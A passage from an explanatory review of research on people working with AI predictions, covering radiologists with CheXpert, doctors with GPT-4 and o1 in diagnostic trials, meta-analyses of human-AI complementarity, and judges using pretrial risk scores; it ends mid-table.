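The average effect combines gains and losses. Seeing the predictions helped when CheXpert gave a condition a very low probability, and hurt when it gave an intermediate one. It also helped radiologists who would have been unsure by themselves, and hurt those who would have been confident that the patient was healthy. An ideal reasoner would not do worse in any of these groups after seeing the predictions, so the radiologists must have been misusing them.

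To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know what each radiologist thought of a patient without the machine. In two of the three versions of the experiment, 68 radiologists read the same patients with and without its predictions. One group waited at least two weeks before seeing a patient again, and the other read all its patients without the machine and then with it. The researchers described the change between the two readings with an equation:

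log-odds with the machine = *b* × (evidence from the machine) + *d* × (log-odds without the machine)

The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a scale on which separate pieces of evidence can be added. For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1, and "evidence from the machine" means only what the prediction adds to the radiologist's own reading. The researchers estimated how much it added with a program that learned how the specialists' verdicts depended jointly on the radiologist's and the machine's probabilities. A person with correlation neglect instead gives the prediction the value it would have for someone who had never seen the X-ray.

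The version of the equation with correlation neglect fitted the data far better than the versions without it. Its estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. The radiologists thus treated the prediction as independent evidence but gave it only about a quarter of the weight that such evidence deserves.

Correlation neglect can explain the harm because it can move an opinion in the wrong direction. If a person's only mistake is giving the machine too little weight, their opinion moves in the right direction but not far enough, and any decision they change as a result improves, so that mistake alone can't explain the harm. Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity, a radiologist working alone puts the chance for this patient at 40%, and the machine puts it at 30%. Since 30% is twice the usual rate, it looks like evidence of disease, and under the fitted equation the radiologist's estimate rises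 from 40% to 47%. But the radiologist has already seen the cloudy patch that raised the machine's estimate. The only new information is that the machine rates the patch as less suspicious than the radiologist does, which may well be a reason to go below 40%. On average, the real radiologists raised their probabilities when the machine's were between 20% and 60%, where an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

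In 22.5% of readings, a radiologist who treated the machine's prediction as independent of their own judgment would adjust in the wrong direction, and seeing the prediction raised the average error by 0.042. In another 25.1%, the radiologist would adjust in the right direction without overshooting, and the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, the radiologist would adjust in the right direction but could overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost cancel.

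The radiologists had been told that CheXpert used only the X-ray, had studied 50 examples of its output, and had passed a comprehension test. So knowing that its information overlapped with their own was evidently not enough to make them allow for the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned incorrectly or misunderstood what the predictions meant.

### Why most cases should go to one or the other

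Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, given how the radiologists actually behaved. The options were the machine alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the machine's prediction, and the rule for choosing among them could use only that prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10, roughly what they had paid. They counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition, a ratio they inferred from the radiologists' own recommendations. Declaring every patient healthy can produce a low average error, but it does not do well on this measure.

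For airspace opacity, the machine should decide almost every case if missing the condition costs less than $100. If missing it is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, in most of them without the prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read everything, this division reduces the harm from errors and cuts the cost of radiologists' time by about half.

Few cases go to the radiologist and CheXpert together because that is seldom the best of the three options. When CheXpert predicts with high confidence that a patient is healthy, its prediction helps the radiologist, but CheXpert does better still by itself. When its prediction is uncertain, the radiologist does better without seeing it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist or CheXpert alone. If radiologists were ideal reasoners, they would never work without the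 prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion holds only as long as the mistakes persist. In this experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with the predictions than without them, and training might raise that share. The calculation also covers only one condition at a time. A radiologist who must look at the X-ray anyway, for instance to check the heart, saves little time when the machine rules out an opacity. Radiologists who received only the cases that were hard for the machine might also come to expect disease more often, which could change how they read X-rays.

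### Doctors with language models

CheXpert gives doctors probabilities without reasons. A language model can explain a diagnosis, suggest alternatives and answer questions, which might make its advice easier to use well. The first trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), had discouraging results. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal reference works, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers.

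The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had written, scored 92%. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors working without it. Goh and colleagues had not expected this and suggested that doctors might need training in writing prompts. In *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy*, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, infers from the gap that many of the doctors disagreed with the model's diagnosis or didn't take it into account.

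A 16-point lead on this scale does not mean 16 more correct diagnoses in every 100, because 15 of the 19 points available for each case were for listing plausible diagnoses and the findings for and against them. Only four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps. A program that fills in every box thoroughly will outscore a busy doctor who names the right disease and writes little else.

Healy and colleagues repeated the comparison in the United Kingdom, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Reasoning*. Each of 22 doctors worked on four cases, two of them with a language model. This time access helped, raising the average score from 66.3% to 73.7%, but the model alone scored 21.3 points higher than the doctors who had it. According to the conversation logs, the doctors asked the model only 30% of the questions in the cases, which may explain the gap.

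The next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested management decisions, such as which tests to order, what to treat and when to wait. These questions often have no single right answer. The 92 doctors, 46 in each group, worked through five cases in which new information arrived in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, and those without it scored 35.7%. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it.

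Doctors with GPT-4 also spent almost two minutes longer on each case, so part of the gain might have come from slowing down. Adjusting for time reduced the gain only from 6.5 points to 5.4, while adjusting for the length of the answers reduced it to 3.7. Longer answers tended to score higher, and wrong suggestions lost no points, so doctors could raise their scores by adding more of the model's ideas. But the length adjustment may go too far, because a doctor who has thought of more also has more to write. Possible harm, which was rated separately, differed little between the groups, with severe harm possible in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

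*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, warns against concluding from the two American trials that language models help with management but not with diagnosis, because the trials also differed in their scoring and in the information doctors received. The gain in the management trial also falls within the range of plausible effects in Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, which ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better.

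### A system built for collaboration

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused Goh and colleagues' six diagnostic cases and scoring, but gave GPT-4 long instructions for working with a doctor. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each possible diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with the system. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave their own first.

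Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, compared with 75% without the model. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, with a median close to the 90% that the abstract reports. The differences between GPT-4 alone and the two groups that saw its analysis could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest gap.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the model's analysis second, because no separate group of doctors worked without the model. Their improvement from 75% to 82% therefore includes whatever they would have gained by looking at the case again. The comparison between 75% and 85% avoids this problem because it involves different doctors, whom the researchers had assigned to the two arrangements at random, in small groups.

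Everett and colleagues credit the design of the system for the better result. GPT-4 alone and doctors alone both scored about the same as in the earlier trial, so neither had become much better at the cases. But the doctors in the new trial had more experience with language models, and because none of them used ordinary GPT-4, the trial can't show how much the special instructions contributed.

The order also affected the model's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often all three of the doctor's diagnoses also appeared in the model's supposedly independent list. This happened in 3% of cases when the model went first and in 48% when the doctor's answers were already in the conversation, although the model had instructions to disregard them. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation is counting their own opinion twice. In principle, the remedy is to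 run the model on the case before it receives the doctor's answer and show the result afterwards.

### Better judgment or better copying?

In none of these trials did doctors with a language model score higher than the model alone. All the gains could therefore have come from copying, like those of the loan officer who copied the model on a random 60% of loans. The last column of the table gives the share of cases on which doctors would have had to copy the model in this way to reach their actual score:

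| Trial | Doctors without model | Doctors with model | Model alone | Copying needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, United States | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Diagnosis, United Kingdom | 66% | 74% | 95% | 26% |
| Management, United States | 36% | 43% | 44% | 91% |
| Purpose-built system, model second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Purpose-built system, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

These figures are rough, and the first row uses medians. In the British study, the doctors put 30% of the questions to the model, but copying a random 26% of its answers would have produced the same score. The scores therefore provide no evidence that the doctors chose their questions well or improved on the answers they got.

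The larger shares in the last three rows mean that the final answers reflected more of the model's ability. Patients benefit from that however it happened, but it doesn't show that the doctors could tell good suggestions from bad ones. A system that shows the model's diagnoses beside the doctor's own also makes copying easier.

The doctors in Everett and colleagues' second-opinion group provide some evidence, because they recorded an answer before seeing the model's. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their score rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. But doctors who blindly copied a better diagnostician would also improve more often than not. Only a count of reliance patterns, like the one for the knee scans, could show whether these doctors copied blindly or judged when to follow the model.

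Comparing doctors by experience gives another clue about whether they copy the model. Doctors who copy end up near the model's level whatever their own skill, so copying should help the weakest most and narrow the differences between doctors. Two smaller studies found this pattern. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, non-specialists went from 60% to 85% correct treatment decisions with the model's support, and junior specialists from 67% to 83%. Non-specialists overtook junior specialists, while expert specialists showed no clear gain. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease in three rounds. Before they saw the model's output, consultants and other blood specialists scored higher than the rest. Afterwards there were no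 detectable differences, but with seven doctors at each level, only large differences could have been detected.

Almost all the improvement in the blood disease study came when the doctors received the model's list of candidate diagnoses, and a further round added no significant gain. The doctors may have copied the model, or the list may have reminded them of rare diseases they hadn't thought of but could recognise. If they were using their own judgment to choose from the list, they should do well even when the correct diagnosis is far down it, and should reject a list that doesn't contain it. Trials with deliberately faulty lists could test this.

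Doctors catch some of the model's errors. In Everett and colleagues' trial, one participant objected when the model's output described a patient's temperature of 99.6°F as a fever, and its reply acknowledged the error. This error was easy to catch because the case included the temperature and any doctor knows the threshold for a fever, while doctors have no such simple check for a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

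### Newer models on the same cases

GPT-4 is now an old model. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, which *Science* published in April, compared OpenAI's later o1 models with doctors in six experiments. Two of these reused the cases from the American trials, so the scores can be set side by side:

| Median score | Management cases | Diagnostic cases |
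|---|---|---|
| Doctors without model | 34% | 74% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 92% |
| o1-preview alone | 89% | 97% |

On the management cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, and o1-preview scored more than twice as high as either. On the diagnostic cases, o1-preview's lead over the doctors just missed statistical significance, because the comparison used only one answer to each of six cases. No doctor in the study used o1-preview as an assistant, so the study doesn't show how well doctors would do with it. They would have more to gain from it than from GPT-4, but also more chances to override a right answer.

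The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The o1 model and two senior doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay, using only what was in the record by then. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could hardly ever tell. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

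| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment on arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The model's lead was largest when patients arrived and their records contained the least information. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The comparison included only two doctors. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes them as specialists in internal medicine, so the model was not compared with emergency doctors. The two scorers agreed on a list's mark only 54% of the time.

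Other results favor the models less clearly. On 143 difficult published cases, o1-preview's first suggestion was right 52% of the time, and its list included the right diagnosis 78% of the time. It was not clearly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* compared models with doctors on 90 questions that language models had written. The models together got 94% right and the doctors 86%, a difference that could be chance. When two doctors answered the same question and settled any disagreement, they scored 92%.

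Even so, a leading model probably now diagnoses written cases more accurately than a typical doctor. The o1 models date from 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues expect their successors to do at least as well.

### What a written case leaves out

By the time a case is written up, someone has already done much of a doctor's work: questioning and examining the patient, ordering tests and deciding which facts to record. Everett and colleagues point out that they took these skills for granted in their trial. The records in the Boston experiment were not edited for it, but they too contained what the staff had found. o1 scored 67% on arrival and 82% at admission, when it also had the information that nurses and doctors had collected in between.

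Text also leaves out much of what a doctor sees and hears. Brodeur and colleagues mention how distressed a patient sounds and what a scan looks like, and cite research suggesting that models reason less well about such material than about text. They add that in an emergency department, deciding who needs attention first, what to do immediately and whether a patient can go home often matters more than a precise diagnosis. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies scientific comment to journalists, says a doctor's work also includes physical examination, teamwork and responsibility for the outcome.

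These omissions affect the pair as well as the machine. When a doctor and a model are given the same page, they have the same data, as in the contest Meehl described. Without side information, the doctor will find complementarity hard to achieve. At a bedside, the doctor may know that the patient looks much worse than the notes suggest, or can't afford the drug the model recommends. The management trial's researchers give the example of a large nodule in the lung. An immediate biopsy may be right for a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may be right for one who doesn't have long to live.

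Whether doctors would combine such knowledge well with a model's advice is a separate question, and the radiologists' results are a reason for doubt.

Studies using written cases also miss some drawbacks of advice. A long list of possible diagnoses earns points on a written case, but on a ward each one may lead to another test, which adds expense and risk. Brodeur and colleagues call for trials in which doctors use these models while treating patients, and which measure safety, efficiency and cost as well as diagnostic accuracy.

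## Pooled evidence from many experiments

Doctors with a language model did not score higher than the model alone in any of the medical trials. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, only some of them medical, to see how often this happens elsewhere.

The meta-analysis covers 74 papers, selected from 5,126 found by searching three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report how well people did alone, how well the machine did alone, and how well the two did together. Many experiments tested several displays or measured performance in several ways, so the papers yield 370 comparisons. Nine in ten comparisons concern decisions, such as classifying an image, and the rest concern open-ended work, such as writing code. In over 95% of the human-machine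 systems, a person had the final say after seeing the machine's output.

To combine results as different as diagnostic accuracy and errors in house prices, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each into Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average with the machine − average of the baseline) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they vary from person to person. *J* is a correction for small samples, about 0.98 for two groups of 20 people. If *s* is 10 percentage points, a gain of 5 points gives a *g* of about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

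*g* also depends on the length of the test. Suppose people average 75% and their true skill has a standard deviation of 5 points. On a 15-image test, luck raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 12 points, so a 5-point gain gives a *g* of 0.4. On a 500-image test, the same gain gives 0.9. Experiments in the pool used both lengths, so the pooled figures are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

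| Comparisons | Pair against person alone | Pair against machine alone | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Machine better alone (249) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Person better alone (121) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | 2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |

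The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. In the last row, the person outperforms the machine, so 0.40 and 0.46 estimate the same quantity. They differ because each column comes from its own statistical model. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed only those 121 comparisons, both estimates were 0.39.

On average, then, the experiments show augmentation but not complementarity. Results varied widely, though, and among the decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair beat both the human alone and the machine alone in 44% of comparisons. The figure of −0.23 compares the pair with the better of the two, which an organisation can choose only if it knows beforehand whether its people or its machine are better. The pair outperformed the worse of the two by 1.14, so an organisation that chose between them by tossing a coin would, on average, have done worse than the pair.

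### Bigger gains, but short of the machine

One earlier study in the pool, by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, shows the pattern in ordinary percentages. They used the same interface, drew participants from the same source and kept the machine's accuracy the same, but changed the task:

| Task | People alone | Machine alone | People with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
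| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People gained 14 points on the hotel reviews, reaching 69%, and 9 points on the birds, reaching 90%, but they outscored the machine only on the birds. They would also have scored 69% on the hotel reviews if they had copied the machine on a random 78% of them. Random copying could not have produced the 90% on the birds, because it would have left people between 73% and 81%.

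The results are much the same across the whole pool. Where the machine was better than people alone, people with its help scored about 0.74 standard deviations above people alone and 0.54 below the machine, so they closed a little under 60% of the gap. This percentage is approximate because the two figures don't use exactly the same standard deviation. Someone who copied the machine on a random 60% of cases and decided the rest alone would have done about as well.

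These results support the claim of Hilgard and colleagues that improving a machine's predictions is not the same as improving human decisions, because much of the machine's advantage did not carry over to people's final decisions. But people gained more when the machine predicted better than they did than when it predicted worse. Other things being equal, an employer who cares only about the decisions people make with help would still want a machine that predicts better than they do.

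### Why pairs lose to better machines

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves or the machine. This is plausible for the hotel reviews, because a person who is right 55% of the time is barely better than chance at telling real reviews from fake ones, and so has little basis for choosing between answers when the machine gives a different one.

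But the pooled pattern could appear even if people were equally good at this everywhere, as two of the studies of doctors reading endoscopy images suggested. Suppose two tasks each have 100 yes-or-no cases. In both, the person and the machine are both right in 50 cases, both wrong in 10, and disagree in 40. The person is right in 25 of the 40 disagreements on the first task, and the machine is right in 25 of the 40 on the second. On both tasks, the person keeps their own answer in 90% of the disagreements where it is right and 70% of those where it is wrong.

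| | Person alone | Machine alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person ahead | 75 | 65 | 77 |
| Machine ahead | 65 | 75 | 71 |

On the second task, the person gains 6 points instead of 2 but still ends up 4 points behind the machine. The pooled experiments show the same pattern. The person is equally good at choosing whom to believe on both tasks, and the results differ only because the baseline changed.

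The example depends on this person being stubborn, like the radiologists with the knee scans. If the person kept only 30% of their right answers and 10% of their wrong ones, the results would flip. The pair would score 71 on the first task and 77 on the second, beating the machine on the task where it was ahead.

Other results in the pool also seem to depend on whether people or the machine did better alone. MIT Sloan (2024), announcing the study, reported that teams of people and AI "showed much potential" in creative tasks. The pair beat the better of the two alone by 0.19 on open-ended work, but fell short by 0.27 on decisions. However, the 0.19 comes from 34 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. On open-ended work the pair was also 0.52 above people and 1.07 above the machine, so people were usually better than the machine, and the pair's advantage may have little to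 do with creativity.

The improvement over time has a similar explanation, since researchers apparently moved towards tasks on which the machine was less far ahead. The average result for people and machines together, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. People's gain from using the machine hardly changed from 2020 to 2022 (0.64, 0.60 and 0.58), then rose to 0.81 in 2023. The combined result changed far more relative to the machine alone, from 0.21 below it in 2020 to 0.67 above it in 2023.

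Records of people's first answers could help tell the two explanations apart. People gave a first answer in 114 of the 370 comparisons, but few research teams have published their data case by case.

Another way to outperform a strong machine is to have the person judge only some of the cases. Only three of the pooled experiments divided the work beforehand. In one, a model classified the images for which its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's confidence, and people classified the rest. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. In another, people edited summaries drafted by a machine, and the results were worse than the summaries people wrote alone. The average effect across the three experiments was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps.

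### Explanations, confidence and feedback

Many of these experiments tried to help people judge the machine by showing them more about its answer. An explanation might highlight the words that led a model to call a review fake, and a confidence display might show an 80% chance that the model is right. On average, neither made a detectable difference. Pairs finished 0.25 below the better party with explanations and 0.21 below without them. They finished 0.12 below with confidence displays and 0.29 below without them, but that gap could be due to chance. People also improved on working alone by about the same amount with or without these aids.

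Julian Berger and 11 co-authors think the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (last revised August 2026), they went back to all 74 papers and recorded how each experiment worked. Typically, people came for a single session, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback.

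Someone who never learns the outcomes can't check whether the machine deserves trust, and an explanation may only make its mistakes more convincing. With feedback, the same explanation becomes something to learn from. A person might notice, for example, that the machine tends to be wrong when it relies on the length of a review. Berger and colleagues therefore expected explanations and feedback to work best together. They compared the pair with the better of the two parties, as Vaccaro and colleagues had:

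| Comparisons | With feedback | Without feedback | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 2.4 |
| With explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 21 |
| Without explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | 0.6 |

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if feedback makes a difference than if it doesn't. A value of 21 is strong evidence that feedback makes a difference, 2.4 is weak evidence that it does, and 0.6 is slight evidence that it doesn't. Among experiments with explanations, the estimated difference between having feedback and not having it is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94.

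The clearest finding in the table is that people who got explanations but no feedback did worse than the better party. The evidence that feedback and explanations together produce complementarity is much weaker. It comes from 24 comparisons in at most five papers, and its interval includes zero.

More seriously, no study in the pool gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks on which the machine was less far ahead, and that alone would improve the result. Berger and colleagues tried to account for this by repeating the analysis, adding one at a time the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. The association between feedback and the result kept the same direction every time, but this method can't rule out several characteristics acting together or a difference that nobody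 recorded. They call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

The averages could also understate the effect of feedback, because most studies report one score for the whole session, combining early cases, before anyone has learned anything, with later ones. Berger and colleagues found three studies with data for each case. In these, people agreed more with a better machine over time, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. Agreeing more would raise their scores even if they had only learned to copy the machine more, and it doesn't show whether they would do better once the machine was removed.

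### Experiments with language models

In 65 of the pool's comparisons, the "AI" was only a set of answers that researchers had prepared to look like a machine's. The pool also ends in June 2023, so it contains almost nothing about the language models people use now. The same three researchers designed *AutoAnalysis* to fill that gap. It covers only generative AI, and it uses AI agents to search for papers, read them and do the calculations, so that it can add new papers as they appear. By 26 October 2026, it included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers.

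People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because more than nine in ten left out the AI's own score. A few unusual experiments also enlarge it, and without them it is 0.20. So the newer figures are no evidence that better models have made complementarity more common, but they are too uncertain to show that it has become rarer.

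Explanations look more useful in this newer pool, where people gained more over working alone if the AI explained its answer. People may have learned from these explanations, since a language model can give facts and arguments that a highlighted word does not. The explanations may also have persuaded them to follow an AI that was usually right. The same analysis found larger gains when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Pairs that divided the work this way also compared more favorably with whichever of the two did better alone. *AutoAnalysis* tested many such characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons, and treats these results as ideas for future experiments.

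The form of an explanation may matter as much as its presence. The format of the advice had a large effect in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment. Doctors who saw a model's standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than doctors without it, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but either gain could have been due to chance.

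For diagnosis in general, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies of 498 doctors and found that access to a language model improved their accuracy by 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29). An update that extends the search to June 2026 includes 42 studies and found almost the same improvement, 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026).

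Comparing doctors with and without a model can't show whether the gain is limited by the technology or by how doctors use it, though Yesil Science concludes from the small effect that the bottleneck is now how doctors use it. The gain of 0.22 could be nearly all that was possible if the models alone were only slightly better than the doctors, or a small part of it if they were far better. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at studies that also tested the model alone, and found that doctors with a model did not consistently beat it. They describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

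### Errors that averages miss

All these figures measure average performance, which may not be why a person is kept involved. An anonymous reviewer raised this objection to an early draft of the 2024 meta-analysis, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, arguing that either the person or the machine is usually better on average, so the pair is unlikely to beat both. In high-stakes work, people supervise machines to catch rare and serious errors. If a machine makes one disastrous mistake in 1,000 cases, a person who catches it but introduces five trivial errors lowers average accuracy and may still be worth having.

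Vaccaro and colleagues accept that accuracy can leave out how much harm an error does, and suggest scores that weight errors by that harm. A typical experiment with 30 cases per person would seldom contain a disastrous mistake, so it would rarely show whether people catch them.

Berger and colleagues found that all 370 comparisons came from laboratory or online experiments, so the pooled evidence also can't show what happens when decisions have consequences.

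## Observation of courts and child protection services that use risk scores

American courts and child protection agencies have used risk scores for years. Their records show how experienced officials treat a machine's advice when a mistake can put someone in jail or leave a child in danger. The records also cover events that researchers could not ethically arrange, such as a computer fault that produced wrong scores for families reported for child abuse.

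Researchers rarely control how a court introduces a risk score. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state began to rely on an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. But courts often adopt such scores as part of wider reforms, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the score caused.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go free until the trial. The judge often sees a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Researchers can later check whether a released defendant did either, but they can't see what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they can't tell whether the detention was a mistake. They call this the *selective labels* problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes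 they see.

In an invented example, a judge and an algorithm consider the same 100 defendants, and each would release 80 of them. Only the judge's decisions take effect.

| Who would release the defendant | Defendants | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm | 70 | 7 |
| Judge only | 10 | 5 |
| Algorithm only | 10 | unknown |
| Neither | 10 | unknown |

Of the 80 people the judge released, 12 reoffended, or 15%. A researcher who scores the algorithm only on cases with known outcomes finds that 7 out of 70 reoffended, or 10%, and concludes that the algorithm is better. This leaves out the 10 defendants whom the algorithm would have released and the judge detained. If the judge had a good reason to detain them that wasn't in the algorithm's data, perhaps 8 of them would have reoffended, and the algorithm's true rate would be 15 out of 80, or 19%. If the judge's reason was bad and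 only 1 would have reoffended, the true rate would be 8 out of 80, or 10%.

One way to deal with the problem is to calculate the best and worst cases. If none of the 10 would have reoffended, the algorithm's rate is 7 out of 80 (9%), and if all of them would have, it is 17 out of 80 (21%). The judge's 15% lies between these bounds, so we can't tell from them whether the judge or the algorithm is better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) calculated such bounds for real bail decisions and found that anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could be doing worse than the algorithm.

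Random assignment of cases gives a more precise answer. Suppose the court gives another 100 defendants, picked at random from the same pool, to a more lenient judge, who releases all 80 that the algorithm would release. If 11 of those 80 reoffend, or about 14%, the algorithm would probably have had a similar rate with the first judge's defendants, since the two groups differ only by chance. That is slightly better than the first judge's 15%. Few real judges release everyone the algorithm would, so Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for the defendants below each of several cut-offs on the algorithm's score.

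### Judges who override the score

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on defendants whom judges had released, and compared it with judges at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that an algorithm can substantially outperform a bail judge working alone.

Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided with the help of risk scores in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm, a simple points system, recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

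The researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, so a judge's results could differ from the algorithm's only if the judge ranked defendants' risk differently, not because the judge was more lenient. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, a figure that the later journal version repeats. Angelova and colleagues estimate that letting the algorithm decide, while releasing the same number of people, would prevent about 300 offences and missed court dates a year.

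They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but this result is much less certain. Among the people judges released, 15.9% got into trouble, while extending the trend gives a rate of 14.7% for all defendants. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have got into trouble, and that judges tended to detain the less risky defendants. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the rate among detained people could be anything from zero to about 20%.

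The comparison with the algorithm is firmer. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated bounds for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A more sophisticated model, built like that of Kleinberg and colleagues, would have lowered the rate of trouble by another 0.4 points, and 95% of judges did worse than that model.

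The other 10% of judges did better than the points system they were using. Complementarity also requires that they did better than they would have without the scores, but the study can't test this because every judge in the city had them. Their success doesn't seem to be luck. For each point that a judge was expected to trail the algorithm by, based on their earlier cases, they trailed it by about 0.7 points in later cases.

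Angelova and colleagues looked for the reason by dividing the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in its formula similarly. Models that imitated each group's decisions from those facts alone would have produced nearly identical results. The stronger judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse, which suggests that information outside the formula helped the stronger judges and misled the weaker ones.

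The weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require a payment for release. Setting the amount well requires guessing what the defendant can afford, and the report had no information about that. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The stronger group includes every judge whose estimated probability of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it is a loose category. As a group, though, these judges kept the rate of trouble 1.5 points below the algorithm's.

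### A trial with and without the score

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether the judge saw a defendant's risk score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal record. It leads to a recommendation of either cash bail, which requires a deposit before release, or a signature bond, which requires none.

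| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
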